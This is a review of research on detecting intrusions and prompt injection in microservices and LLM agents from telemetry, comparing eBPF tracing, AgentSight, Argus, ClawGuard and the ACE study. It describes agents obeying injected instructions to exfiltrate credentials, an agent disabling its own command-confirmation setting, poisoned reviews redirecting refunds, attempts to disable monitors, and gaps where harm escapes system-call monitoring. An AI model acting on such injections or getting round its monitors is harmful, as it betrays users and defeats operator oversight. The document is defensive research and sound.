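An online shop usually runs as a set of small programs, or microservices, that call one another. Operators already collect metrics, logs and traces from them to find faults. *Can Graph-Based Microservice Performance Detection Be Used for Microservice Intrusion Detection?* (Ma, 2026) tests whether the same records reveal intruders.

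Ma built an artificial shop with six services: a front end, login, catalogue, cart, orders and payment. Scripts imitated customers who browsed, searched, logged in and bought things. Ma ran 50 trials, ten for each of five attacks: a flood of requests, password guessing, SQL injection, simulated data theft, and server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker tries to make a server contact addresses the attacker chooses. Each trial had a period of normal traffic and a period of attack.

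Ma turned each of 21,438 requests into a graph. The nodes are the services that handled the request, and the edges are the calls between them. Each service has 25 numbers attached. Nine are performance metrics from around the time of the request, and the other 16 summarise the words in the service's log entries, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere. A graph neural network then labelled each request as normal or as one of the five attacks.

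With a random split, the network labelled 96.2% of the test requests correctly. It caught 99.6% of flood requests, 98.3% of SQL injections, 94.6% of data theft, 89.3% of SSRF and 88.5% of password guesses. It also labelled 5.3% of normal requests as attacks.

This split put requests from the same trial in both the training and test sets, as Zavrak's split did with tasks. Ma therefore repeated the test with each trial entirely in one set and compared different inputs. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

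| Input to the graph network | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Request path only | 66.0% | 0.405 |
| Logs only | 81.3% | 0.734 |
| Metrics only | 86.6% | 0.825 |
| Logs and metrics | 87.9% | 0.777 |

The path alone was a poor basis for detecting attacks. A password guess passes through the same front end and login service as a customer's login. Adding logs nearly doubled the macro F1, presumably because they record events that the path doesn't show. Ma expects logs to help most with attacks that hardly affect performance, but doesn't break down the comparison of inputs by attack.

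Adding logs to metrics lowered the macro F1, because the combined version caught only 3.3% of password guesses. Ma trained the networks in this comparison for five passes over the data, not the 100 used for the 96.2% result, so longer training might have helped somewhat. A more basic problem is that one failed login could come from a forgetful customer, and a detector that examines requests one at a time can't count the failures. Ma suggests adding such a count or examining sequences of requests.

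The graph contributed little. A random forest given the same logs and metrics, but not the connections between services, reached 97.1% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.980 on the stricter split. Zavrak found a similar result with tool calls.

Even the stricter scores may overstate how well these methods identify individual malicious requests. Ma labelled requests by whether they fell in an attack period, and a service's metrics describe everything it was doing at the time. A detector could therefore score well by recognising that an attack was under way, which would be useful but less specific than identifying the malicious requests.

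The shop in Ma's study has no AI assistant, and all five attacks are conventional intrusions, so the 96.2% does not measure detection of prompt injection. An injected review can take effect when one customer asks an ordinary question, without the thousands of requests that a flood involves.

### Linking system calls to a request

System calls give a much more detailed record than service metrics. On Linux, many monitoring tools collect them with eBPF, which lets an operator attach small programs to kernel events, such as the opening of a file, without altering the kernel or the application. The kernel loads a program only after verifying that it will finish and stay within permitted memory. Kostopoulos, Tsakonas and Markakis (2026), in *eBPF-Based Cybersecurity Mechanisms*, reviewed 54 peer-reviewed security studies and found a median processor overhead of 2.4%, although programs attached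 to the kernel's busiest paths used 10% to 20%.

The simplest detectors apply fixed rules to these records. The default rules in Falco, a popular open-source tool, do little better than chance on agents. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.565 and 0.572, and attributes the weak results to rules designed for ordinary server workloads. An agent may start shells, search through folders and contact outside addresses as part of legitimate work.

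To judge whether a system call is legitimate, a detector needs to know what prompted it. The kernel records which process made the call, but not which customer's question led to it. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) explains that an application's record of a shell command doesn't prove that the command ran, and a kernel record of a connection doesn't identify the agent behind it. Distributed tracing can link these records only for programs that developers have instrumented. An investigator who instead matches events by their timing may blame one agent for another's actions if both were working at the same time.

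The ExecWeave system links a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process within a short period fits. If several fit, it leaves the link blank. This worked as intended when all the candidates were on record. When evidence was missing, ExecWeave could still find a single match and treat it as unique, so a unique match does not prove cause.

ExecWeave's portable collector checks the machine at intervals, so it can easily miss a process that starts and ends between two checks. It also slows jobs down. Across three workloads, it increased the median running time by 62.3% to 408.8%, so a one-minute job would take about 1.6 to 5 minutes.

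Separating the sessions from the start is easier. King and colleagues ran each agent session in its own container with its own tracer. In a check of 30 sessions, none of the 8,240 recorded events came from the wrong session. This setup suits a coding agent that starts afresh for each task better than a shopping assistant that serves many customers from one long-running process.

Process ancestry links a program to the program that started it, so it can miss connections made through shared files. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, tested a case where an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read the file and wrote to its own log. Ancestry did not connect the two scripts because the agent had not started the monitoring script. The application's trace did not connect them either, because it contained only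 the agent's side.

Agent-Warden covers this gap by marking each file that the agent's processes write and each process that later reads a marked file. It reconstructed the full chain in all 120 runs, on two types of machine, and slowed a demanding test workload by 0.2% to 3.5%. The marks show possible influence but do not prove that any data moved. They disappear when the machine restarts or when the kernel drops its in-memory record of the file. Agent-Warden also does not classify chains as malicious or benign, because that requires knowing something about what the agent was supposed to do.

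### AgentSight: model traffic beside system calls

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, get that knowledge from the messages between the agent and its model. AgentSight works in four steps:

1. It attaches to the encryption library on the agent's machine and copies each message to or from the model while the message is in plain text. The operator doesn't have to change the agent's code, and another company can run the model.
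2. It records when the agent's processes start programs, open files or make connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that don't descend from the agent.
3. It links each model response to the events that followed from it. It uses process ancestry, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response, and matching arguments, such as a file name in the response that reappears in a system call.
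4. It writes the linked events into a log and asks a second language model to assess them as a security analyst would. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

AgentSight collects this evidence through the operating system, but much of it is application-layer content, so an operator who keeps only metadata could not use AgentSight in this form.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on one prompt injection. They asked a coding agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden injection. The agent then sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the page visit to the transfer. The second model gave a high-confidence attack score, with the explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

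This shows that the four steps can work together, but one case is too few to give a useful detection rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%. Zheng and colleagues also don't report how the second model judged harmless builds, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and a model that called every build an attack would have passed the same test.

The accuracy of the links is also uncertain. Zheng and colleagues say that their three clues together "definitively establish" cause and effect, but they don't measure how often the links are right. Wong and Chen's results cast doubt on the claim, at least where several agents run at once. A matching file name or web address is stronger evidence than timing, though two agents working on the same project may well use the same files.

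AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average: 3.4% when it explored a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. In the code-writing task, the difference was about one second in 23, which ordinary variation in the model's response time could easily produce. They give no figures for the cost or speed of the second model, which works separately from the agent.

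### Argus: checking system calls against the request

AgentSight reports an attack but does not stop it. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, which is designed to do both. Like AgentTracer, Argus works out what the user's request permits. It then applies those permissions to system calls while the agent is still running.

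Argus treats text as the user's only if it matches something the user entered through a channel that the kernel can monitor, such as the command line. Web pages and tool results don't arrive that way, so an injection in them can't add permissions. A language model that receives only the user's text then lists the files and addresses the user named and what the user wants done with each. Argus discards any item that the user's text doesn't support. For example, a request to summarise a report allows the agent to read the report but not to delete it.

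Users rarely mention everything a task needs, so the operator can also grant general permissions, such as access to trusted software repositories. The agent can normally change files in its working folder.

Argus pauses a process before it does something with effects outside the task, such as sending data over the network or deleting a file that existed before the session. If the permissions cover the operation, it goes ahead. Otherwise, a separate model (GPT-4.1 mini in the tests) judges whether the task requires it. Argus also tracks processes that have read sensitive files, such as stored passwords, and restricts where they can send data. Most other operations, including ordinary file reads, proceed immediately.

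If Argus rejects an operation, it ends only the process responsible and its child processes. The agent receives an error, as it would from any failed command, and can try another way to complete the task. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

Kashyap and colleagues also built a benchmark, ORBIT, because most existing ones only simulate tools and so produce no real system calls. ORBIT runs the agent's commands in a real shell. It has 126 attack runs in nine groups and 43 benign runs. Most of the attacks are injections in retrieved content. The rest include attempts to disable the monitor, attacks adapted to Argus's policy, and malicious instructions in the user's own task. Each successful attack leaves a recognisable trace, such as a particular file, and the benchmark checks for that trace instead of relying on Argus's alarms. The researchers repeated each run five times and counted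 an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Agent's model | Attacks that failed without Argus | Attacks that failed with Argus | Harmless runs flagged | Tasks completed without / with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7% | 61.1% | 0% | 98.4% / 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 72.1% | 4.7% | 100% / 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9% | 100% | 0% | 96.8% / 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 43.2% | 63.1% | 27.9% | 98.4% / 97.6% |

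On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus and 45.5% failed without it, an improvement of 28.6 percentage points. The 74.1% includes attacks that the agent ignored without any help, so it is not a detection rate. The improvement was largest for GPT-5.1, which followed nearly every injection when unprotected.

The results for the nine groups show that these totals don't all cover the same attacks. Most leave out the 15 attempts to disable the monitor, but GPT-5.1's figure with Argus includes them. Counting all 126 attacks in every total gives averages of 74.0% with Argus and 40.1% without it. This supports the reported result with Argus and makes the improvement somewhat larger than reported. However, those 15 attacks could reasonably be left out of the unprotected figures, since an unprotected agent has no monitor to disable.

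The averages hide large differences between kinds of attack. With every model, at least 73.3% of attacks failed when the injection tried to make the agent run a command, steal credentials or leak information from build logs. In the three groups of attacks designed around injections in files, search results or web pages, only 20% to 46.7% failed with GPT-5.1, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2. Kashyap and colleagues explain that these attacks use operations also common in legitimate work, so Argus depends more on the separate model's judgement. Three of the six adapted attacks succeeded against each of the same three models.

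With GPT-5.1, 14 of the 15 attacks in the user's own task also succeeded. This is unsurprising because Argus treats the user's text as the source of permission, and Kashyap and colleagues exclude direct injection by the user from its scope. They also exclude attacks that use only authorised operations, such as writing false content to a file the user asked the agent to edit.

Argus's false alarm rate varied widely between agents, even with the same settings. It flagged 12 of the 43 harmless runs with GLM-5.2, including all five web tasks, but none with GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7. An operator would therefore need to measure the rate again after changing the agent's model. Zero false alarms in 43 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

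Argus reduced the share of tasks that agents completed by only 0.7 percentage points on average, probably because an agent can often work around a single failed command. However, the detailed results give these completion rates for attack runs, so they are weaker evidence of how false alarms affect ordinary work. Kashyap and colleagues report only one timing, the 21.2 milliseconds it takes to attach Argus to an agent. They don't report how long operations wait for a verdict.

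They also ran other defences on the same attacks with GPT-5.1. With DataSentinel, which examines retrieved text before the agent reads it, 22.2% of attacks failed, and 20.9% of harmless runs were flagged. CaMeL restricts the agent's tool calls according to a plan and a set of permissions. It came much closer to Argus, with 54.8% of attacks failing, but the agent completed only 77.0% of its tasks. Only about eight more attacks failed with Argus than with CaMeL, so Argus's clearer advantage is that it interferes less.

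Argus runs only on Linux and follows the processes descending from one agent. It can't connect the actions of several agents that run separately and exchange messages.

### Trust in a host's own records

An agent under an attacker's influence can omit events from an application log if the agent or its framework writes that log. It has less opportunity to alter kernel records, because the kernel produces them without relying on the agent. Zheng and colleagues call AgentSight's data collection points "tamper-proof", which is true only while the attacker controls neither the kernel nor the monitoring software. An attacker with administrator rights may be able to stop the recording or change its contents.

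Other researchers state this assumption openly. Cui and colleagues assume a trustworthy kernel, and King and colleagues assume that the agent does not interfere with the tracer. Kashyap and colleagues trust the kernel and Argus itself, but they also protect Argus by running its main program under a separate user account, and the agent lacks the privileges to interfere. No attack in ORBIT disabled Argus. This is good evidence that the separation works against an agent with ordinary permissions, but the researchers excluded attacks on the kernel.

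Researchers have paid less attention to weaknesses in eBPF itself. Kostopoulos and colleagues found that 52 of the 54 studies they reviewed did not address them. Those 52 studies mostly take the integrity of the recording mechanism for granted, though this doesn't mean that their systems are insecure.

With prompt injection, the risk depends largely on the permissions the operator has given the agent, since those are all the attacker initially gains. If the agent runs as an ordinary user, the attacker needs a further weakness to reach the kernel's records, but an agent with administrator rights may already have enough access. Even records that nobody has tampered with can mislead, because they may contain text an attacker wrote, such as a file name.

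### ClawGuard: radio emissions from the machine

*ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is designed for the worst case, in which an attacker controls the operating system and can forge every record on the machine. It therefore collects evidence from outside the machine. A processor and its memory emit weak radio signals, which change as the machine moves between calculation, memory access, storage and waiting. ClawGuard picks up these signals with two radio receivers about two centimetres from the computer. The equipment costs around $1,500 and has no connection to the computer's software.

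ClawGuard examines one agent task at a time, such as analysing a database or compressing log files, which typically lasts several seconds. It divides each recording into overlapping half-second windows so that a brief attack isn't averaged out over a longer task. For each window, it calculates 320 numbers that describe the strength, shape and timing of the signals, and corrects them for changes in temperature. A random forest then labels the window as background, normal work or an attack, and ClawGuard combines the labels to classify the whole recording.

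A radio signal contains no request identifier, so in the full design the defender compares the observed activity with a trusted record of the workflow the agent is supposed to carry out. That record must reach the monitor by a route that doesn't depend on the compromised machine. Gan and colleagues have not yet tested this comparison on a large scale. Their results cover only the simpler task of recognising attack activity in recordings, and they used event records from the agent's machine to find the relevant part of each recording. In a real deployment, ClawGuard would have to use the planned schedule instead.

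The main test split had 11,800 recordings, 1,650 of them with attacks. ClawGuard caught all 1,650 and flagged about 118 (1.16%) of the normal recordings, with an AUROC of 0.9945. But the researchers later found that one of the two radio frequencies partly reflected how the operating system was adjusting the processor's speed. The result therefore depends partly on the host's software, which ClawGuard was meant not to rely on.

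They then chose new frequencies by measurement and collected new recordings. ClawGuard judged 88.3% of these correctly and caught 90.3% of attacks, but recognised only 70% of background recordings. Most of its errors were false alarms. Gan and colleagues consider these results more relevant to deployment than the main ones, and they are probably the better guide for an operator. However, they cover only 14 of the 22 attack types, because filtering the data removed the other eight.

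ClawGuard is much worse at identifying which task a machine is performing. Its macro F1 was 0.894 with three tasks to choose from, but 0.146 with 16. Many tasks use the processor and memory in similar ways. The signals also drift, and the measurements contained about 18 times as much information about the recording session as about the task. Gan and colleagues therefore tested the system on sessions absent from its training data. The poor recognition is a problem for the full design, which has to identify the agent's actions to compare them with a planned workflow.

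The method also transferred poorly to other hardware. In a small test on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, the researchers had 155 recordings of 22 attack types. They concluded that this was too few to identify individual types and that performance could collapse between recording sessions. They expect ClawGuard to need recalibration for each new device and environment.

Gan and colleagues describe ClawGuard as a physical consistency check and "not a semantic oracle". It can respond to an injection only if the injection changes what the computer does, and it can't distinguish an attack from an authorised task if both produce the same emissions. It also requires physical access to the machine, which a shop that rents cloud servers wouldn't normally have.

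## When an injection in retrieved data shows up in telemetry and when it does not

A poisoned review reaches the shop's assistant when a customer asks an innocent question and the search returns the review because it is relevant, just as it would return a harmless one. Until the model processes the review, only the review's text is unusual in the request's records. If the model then doesn't follow the injected instructions, the rest of the request is ordinary too. System-level telemetry can therefore reveal the injection only if the model follows it and this changes what the system does.

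A direct attacker is more exposed than one who hides an injection in retrieved data. Ahmed and colleagues assume a direct attacker who can send unlimited automated queries, and a gateway would log every attempt. Someone who hides an injection in a support ticket may leave a single record, in a different system and weeks before the model retrieves the ticket.

Because the effect depends on obedience, there is a ceiling on how many injections telemetry can catch. Let *q* be the share of injections that the model obeys, *d* the share of obeyed injections that a detector flags, and *f* its false-positive rate. An ignored injection looks like a harmless request, so

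share of all injections flagged = *q* × *d* + (1 − *q*) × *f*.

If the model obeys 2% of injections, a telemetry detector that catches every obeyed injection and has a 1% false-positive rate flags about 3% of all injections. About a third of those flags are false positives that happen to fall on injections the model ignored. This estimate leaves out small side effects, such as the extra time the model takes to read a longer review. Such a detector may be good enough for an operator who only wants to know when an attack has worked. An operator who wants to remove poisoned reviews before one succeeds needs a detector that reads the text.

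### One review, three outcomes

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to check whether she can still return her headphones and, if so, to arrange the refund. Normally the assistant retrieves five passages, looks up her order, calls the refund tool and replies. This time one of the retrieved reviews contains an injection, and the model follows it.

The injection might change only the answer. The assistant arranges the refund correctly, then recommends a particular seller for her next pair.

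The injection might instead change an argument in a tool call. For example, the assistant calls the refund tool, as it would have anyway, but gives the attacker's bank account as the destination.

The assistant can start a new process only if it has more access than most shops would give it. Suppose it also has a tool for running scripts, which it uses to make shipping labels. The injection gets it to start a program that reads a file of stored passwords and sends the file to an outside server.

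The table compares the records of each outcome with those of the same request without an injection.

| Record | Changed answer | Changed argument | New process and connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the retrieved documents | Same | Same | Same |
| Default trace | Same steps, slightly longer reply | Same steps | An extra tool call |
| Tool arguments | Same | Different account | The new command |
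| Refund service's log | Same | Different account | Same |
| System calls on the assistant's machine | Almost the same | Almost the same | A new program, a file read and a connection |
| Text of the reply | Different | Possibly the same | Possibly the same |

A real operator has no clean copy of the request to compare with, so a difference is useful only if it stands out from the ordinary variation between customers. The outside server probably stands out, but the bank account doesn't, because every customer has a different one. The operator would have to check it against the account that paid for the order.

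Published attacks include all three outcomes. The chatbots that Ahmed and colleagues tested had a document store but no tools, so a successful attack could change only the answer. They judged success from the reply, for example by checking whether it contained near-verbatim fragments of the system prompt. Their defence therefore includes a check on the reply before the customer receives it. An operator who kept only metadata would have little evidence of such an attack beyond the reply's length.

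*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tests changed arguments with 90 cases set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In one, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item. The order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely supports $1,074.99. The agent must issue a refund either way, so a successful attack changes only the amount. The harm is in a structured field, like the refund amount, in 52 of the cases and in free text, such as the body of an email, in the other 38.

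Across five models, 17.0% of the attacks succeeded without a defence. A defence that checked tool calls against a policy reduced this only to 15.4%, because the manipulated calls generally used tools that the task needed. This experiment measured prevention, but a detector that relies only on which tools ran would have the same difficulty.

Reading the text doesn't catch every injection either. Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that finds and removes injections. With it in place, attacks that told the agent what outcome to pursue succeeded 2.4% of the time, while false claims about the current situation succeeded 12.1% of the time. Some researchers would call those claims misinformation, but Zhang and colleagues count them as injection because the buyer has no authority to decide the amount.

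In the attack that AgentSight recorded, a coding agent started a new process and opened a connection to send a list of user accounts to an outside server. Kashyap and colleagues cite another example, a 2025 vulnerability in GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Instructions in a file led the agent to edit its own settings so that it no longer asked the user to confirm commands, and it then ran the attacker's command. Both the edit and the command required system calls.

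### The same attacks in two kinds of record

The September 2026 ACE study by King and colleagues tests which attacks show up in which kinds of telemetry. ACE, short for Agent Cross-Layer Evidence, is a collection of 4,047 sessions in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could read, write and search files, run commands and fetch web pages. For each session, King and colleagues kept the application-layer evidence (the transcript and the list of tools offered to the agent) and the system calls, which averaged about 3,500.

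The researchers used 17 threat models, most of which pair a way into the session with an attacker's goal. The ways in included poisoned files, web pages, retrieved documents and memory files, as well as malicious requests from the user. In nearly half the sessions, the agent used third-party tools, many of which they had altered to imitate a compromised software package.

Ten detectors then scored the sessions using application evidence, system calls or both. Four were classifiers that received counts and sizes, such as the number of tool calls or of outside addresses contacted. Three were general Qwen models acting as judges, and three were small language models fine-tuned for the task. These six read the transcript and a short summary of the system calls.

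The table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors for each type of attack. Every type also appeared in the training data. The judges had no such training, and their worked examples covered every broad family of attack but not every type.

| Attack type | Ways in, besides altered tools | Successful attacks | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command injection | Files, web pages, memory, user | 264 | 0.812 | 0.846 | 0.915 |
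| Direct reading of credentials | Files, memory, user | 227 | 0.876 | 0.882 | 0.978 |
| Directed file writing | Files, memory, user | 162 | 0.967 | 0.962 | 0.970 |
| Retrieval reference injection | Retrieved documents | 53 | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Resource exhaustion | Agent's built-in tools | 109 | 0.915 | 0.939 | 0.973 |
| Silent exfiltration through logging | None | 244 | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
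| Injection in tool descriptions | None | 113 | 0.783 | 0.756 | 0.902 |
| Altered tool schema | None | 85 | 0.672 | 0.844 | 0.867 |
| Exfiltration by network redirect | None | 37 | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.871 |
| Preference manipulation | None | 29 | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| Multi-stage persistence | None | 24 | 0.883 | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| Audit-log poisoning | None | 11 | 0.608 | 0.932 | 0.954 |

Silent exfiltration and retrieval reference injection give opposite results. In silent exfiltration, an altered tool does the job the agent asked for but also reads credentials and copies them into a log. Neither step appears in the transcript, so application evidence scored only 0.586. The tool must make system calls to open or write a file, and system call evidence scored 0.976.

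In retrieval reference injection, a retrieved document changes what the agent writes, as with the changed answer in the shop example. King and colleagues describe the effect as entirely textual, with no distinctive pattern of system calls. The evidence is in the transcript, where the detectors scored 0.906, compared with 0.703 on system calls.

Preference manipulation, which steers the agent's choices, was hard to detect from either kind of record alone, with scores of 0.687 and 0.701, but combining the two raised the score to 0.834. Combined evidence scored highest for every attack type except silent exfiltration, where it was only 0.006 lower.

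Harmless sessions also make many system calls. The median harmless session started seven programs and made 29 network connections, while the median attack started seven and made 31. The two groups differ noticeably only in their most extreme sessions. One attack in a hundred started more than 23,000 programs, while one harmless session in a hundred started more than 63.

This overlap explains why Falco's default rules did so badly. King and colleagues applied every rule their recordings could support, and every session set off at least one, so the rules caught all the attacks but also flagged all the harmless sessions. Claude Code routinely writes hidden temporary files and opens system files that Falco treats as sensitive. Counting the different rules each session set off hardly helped separate attacks from harmless sessions, so the AUROC stayed near chance. An operator using Falco's default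 rules can't assume they cover an AI agent.

### Which of these attacks came from retrieved data

The contrast between 0.703 and 0.976 illustrates how the two layers differ, but it doesn't compare two injections in retrieved data. Silent exfiltration came only from altered tools, whose own code did the damage without the agent having to obey any instruction. Preference manipulation also came only from altered tools, so its scores don't measure injected documents either.

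At least 731 of the 1,358 successful attacks in ACE, more than half, came from altered tools. Some of those tools put injected text into their descriptions or results, but others only ran malicious code.

Shell-command and credential-theft attacks are better evidence about retrieved data, since some of them arrived in files the agent read. The system-call scores for these two attack types, 0.846 and 0.882, suggest that an injection can become fairly visible when it leads to a new process or an unusual file access. But King and colleagues don't break the scores down by how the attacks arrived, so these figures also cover attacks that came through altered tools or from malicious users.

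Even the 53 retrieval attacks include some from altered tools. With 53 attacks and 99 harmless or ineffective sessions, a single detector's score typically has a standard error of 0.046 on application evidence and 0.064 on system calls. The gap of 0.203 between the two is probably real, but the gain of 0.021 from combining them could easily be chance. For the attack type closest to a poisoned review, ACE therefore provides no clear evidence that adding system calls to the transcript improves detection.

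Attacks under three threat models never succeeded because the agent refused them. In one, a web page tried to redirect data to the attacker. The other two were multi-step attacks that used both files and web pages. The refusals are a good sign for the agent, but they leave detection of successful attacks by these routes untested.

Some attack designs also had no effect visible in either kind of record. In the most relevant group, a tool only returns false content, so the calls and system activity are normal and the transcript contains a plausible result. King and colleagues say that detecting these attacks would require a further check on the content of tool results.

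### Attack families absent from training

Real attackers can do things that weren't in a detector's training data. King and colleagues therefore sorted the 12 types into seven families and held out each family in turn, along with harmless sessions that used the same tools. These are the average AUROCs for one detector of each kind:

| Detector | Application evidence | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
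| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-80B as judge | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.810 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

XGBoost had scored 0.922 on application evidence when it trained on all the families, so much of what it learned from that evidence was specific to familiar attacks. All ten detectors did better with both kinds of evidence than with application evidence alone. Compared with system calls alone, four detectors did clearly better with both kinds and Llama did worse. For the other five, the difference could be chance.

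Llama's 0.922 is the highest score in the held-out tests, but it depends heavily on the names of network addresses and temporary files in the session summaries it received. When King and colleagues replaced most of these names with generic labels in both training and testing, the score fell to 0.759. Names can be legitimate clues, since the destination of a connection matters, but they may also reflect how the researchers built their attacks. XGBoost never received names, and its 0.750 on system calls is probably a more realistic guide to performance on unfamiliar attacks.

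None of these averages shows how well the detectors would recognise an unfamiliar retrieval attack. King and colleagues give no held-out scores for individual attack types because each score would rest on a single test, one of which had only 11 attacks. A side experiment comes closer, in which they trained BERT, a small language model, on the system-call summaries and reported its score for each held-out family. BERT averaged 0.836 but scored only 0.606 on the injection family, which contains retrieval reference injection, injection in tool descriptions and preference manipulation. With a standard error of 0.089, that score is not clearly better than chance. Scores for the other families ranged from 0.752 to 0.997.

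So the average for held-out families is too optimistic for injections that mainly affect text. The low score is more consistent with the visibility argument than with a general weakness in the method, because the same detector scored 0.997 on persistence and 0.978 on directed file writing.

King and colleagues also tested detectors on 592 sessions from a different agent, which used Mistral's Devstral 2 model and a program they wrote. The detectors had been trained or prompted with the same families of attack from the main collection. XGBoost scored 0.842 and the Qwen judge 0.998, but TabPFN fell to 0.662 because it relied on the number of temporary files, and the new agent often created none. An operator may therefore have to retrain a detector after changing the agent's software, even if the attacks stay the same. This test left out the injection family, so it provides no evidence about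 retrieval attacks.

### Attacks without an effect

A session counted as an attack in ACE only if its records contained the effect the researchers expected. For 70 of the 141 attack designs, they looked for that effect only in the system calls, and for another 57 they used application evidence at least in part. The detectors searched those same records for signs of attack. Requiring a visible effect is a sensible way to confirm that an attack worked, but it favours detection, because an attack that left none couldn't count as a miss.

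To check how much this mattered, King and colleagues rescored seven trained detectors on the held-out families using broader definitions. One definition added sessions in which the agent used the poisoned item but the expected effect didn't appear. This changed the AUROCs by −0.045 to +0.010. The added sessions made up about a fifth of the enlarged group, so the detectors could still have done noticeably worse on them.

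Under a broader definition that also included sessions in which the agent never used the poisoned item, the scores fell by 0.081 to 0.179 from their original values, to between 0.496 and 0.787. XGBoost with both kinds of evidence fell from 0.850 to 0.709, and Llama with system calls fell from 0.922 to 0.752.

We would expect that drop from the argument about visibility. A poisoned item that the agent never uses can't change what the agent does, so a detector that looks for effects has nothing to find. These sessions shouldn't count as failures if the operator only wants to know about successful attacks, but they matter if the operator hopes to find every poisoned document from telemetry.

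King and colleagues picked out 239 attacks whose effect appeared at least partly in application evidence. Even on these attacks, the fine-tuned language models scored 0.37 to 0.42 higher on held-out families with system calls than with application evidence. Where an attack has its effect therefore doesn't determine which record a detector will use best. A model trained on transcripts may fail on unfamiliar wording, while a model that reads system-call summaries can use side effects or, less helpfully, names left over from the researchers' attack setup.

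All the ACE sessions were short, with a median length of about nine seconds, and each involved one agent. The detectors scored each session as a whole, and only after it had finished, so an alarm would come too late to stop a refund and wouldn't identify which review had caused it. King and colleagues also leave out attacks that unfold over several sessions.

The researchers report how many attacks the detectors caught at a fixed false-positive rate only for sessions with third-party tools. For poisoned documents, they report only AUROCs. In the tool sessions, XGBoost with both kinds of evidence caught 86.2% of attacks while flagging just under 1% of the other sessions, but it had trained on the same families, and the researchers set the threshold using the test data. An open-source Cisco scanner that reads tool descriptions in advance caught 15.9% of attacks and flagged 16.3% of the other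 sessions.

### Whether harm has to pass through system calls

Kashyap and colleagues built Argus on the argument that an attacker can't escape detection just by rephrasing an injection. A model produces only text, and some program has to act on that text before anything happens to the machine. An ordinary program can't open a file, start another program or connect to a server without making a system call to the kernel, so the harmful operation ends up as a system call however the injection is worded and whichever tool the agent uses.

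This is right for harm to the machine itself, and it is an advantage over reading text. In the Copilot attack, the agent could turn off the request for confirmation, which was part of the application, but it could not run the command without a system call.

But a detector also has to recognise which system calls are harmful. An injected instruction to read a file uses the same call as the customer's request to read it. Argus stopped a much smaller share of the attacks that relied on ordinary file reads, searches and web requests than of the attacks that ran unusual commands. ClawGuard has the same limitation with radio emissions.

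System-call telemetry doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself. The assistant sends a misleading reply with the same system calls as an honest one, and the kernel doesn't record which is true. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that controlling an agent's actions does not prevent harm that consists only of text, such as a misleading summary.

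Remote services are a more serious gap for a shop, because most of what its assistant can do happens through them. When the assistant issues a refund, the kernel on its machine records a connection to the refund service and the number of bytes sent. It doesn't record the bank account in readable form, since the program normally encrypts the message before passing it to the kernel. AgentSight and Argus can copy messages before encryption, but those copies are application-layer content. Argus uses them to find the user's request, and it permits network traffic by destination. If the shop has approved the refund service's address, those network permissions allow a refund to the attacker as well as one to the customer.

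The refund happens on another machine. If the shop owns that machine, it can collect system calls there, but they would mostly show the refund program updating its database, as it does for every refund. If a payment company owns the machine, the shop has no access to its system calls. The account number would still be in the refund service's log, and in the application's record of the tool call if the operator keeps the call's arguments.

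Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that agents reach some tools over the network, and that browser agents act through an interface that system calls don't fully reveal. If an agent clicks a button to confirm an order, the browser sends a request to a site it already had open, much as it would after any other click.

ACE can't show how often this happens, because it involved no real outside services. A laboratory server intercepted all traffic leaving the container, and the altered tools ran inside the container, where the researchers could record their system calls. The 0.976 figure for silent exfiltration depends on that setup. If a vendor ran the same tool on its own servers, the tool could copy whatever the agent sent it, and the system calls that made the copy would occur on those servers instead of in the container.

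## Combining evidence across services and sessions

If an injected review redirects a customer's refund, the evidence is spread across several of the shop's services. The review service recorded who posted the review, perhaps weeks earlier. The assistant's trace covers the search and the model call, and the refund service's log contains the attacker's account number. Each record looks ordinary by itself. A trace identifier can connect the model call to the refund if both services pass it along, but the attacker posted the review before that trace began. To connect the refund to the person who posted the review, an investigator needs the retrieved review's identifier, which OpenTelemetry does not record by default.

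King and colleagues got their gain by pairing transcripts and system calls from a single container. Matching records from separate services can be harder. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes a secret that enters a system through a configuration file. In a later session, an agent summarises the secret in neutral prose for a weekly digest, and in another session the agent sends the digest out with a status update. Nothing marks the digest as derived from a secret. Sessions can also affect one another through a database row, a shared file or a task queue, often with no record of which prompt produced the contents.

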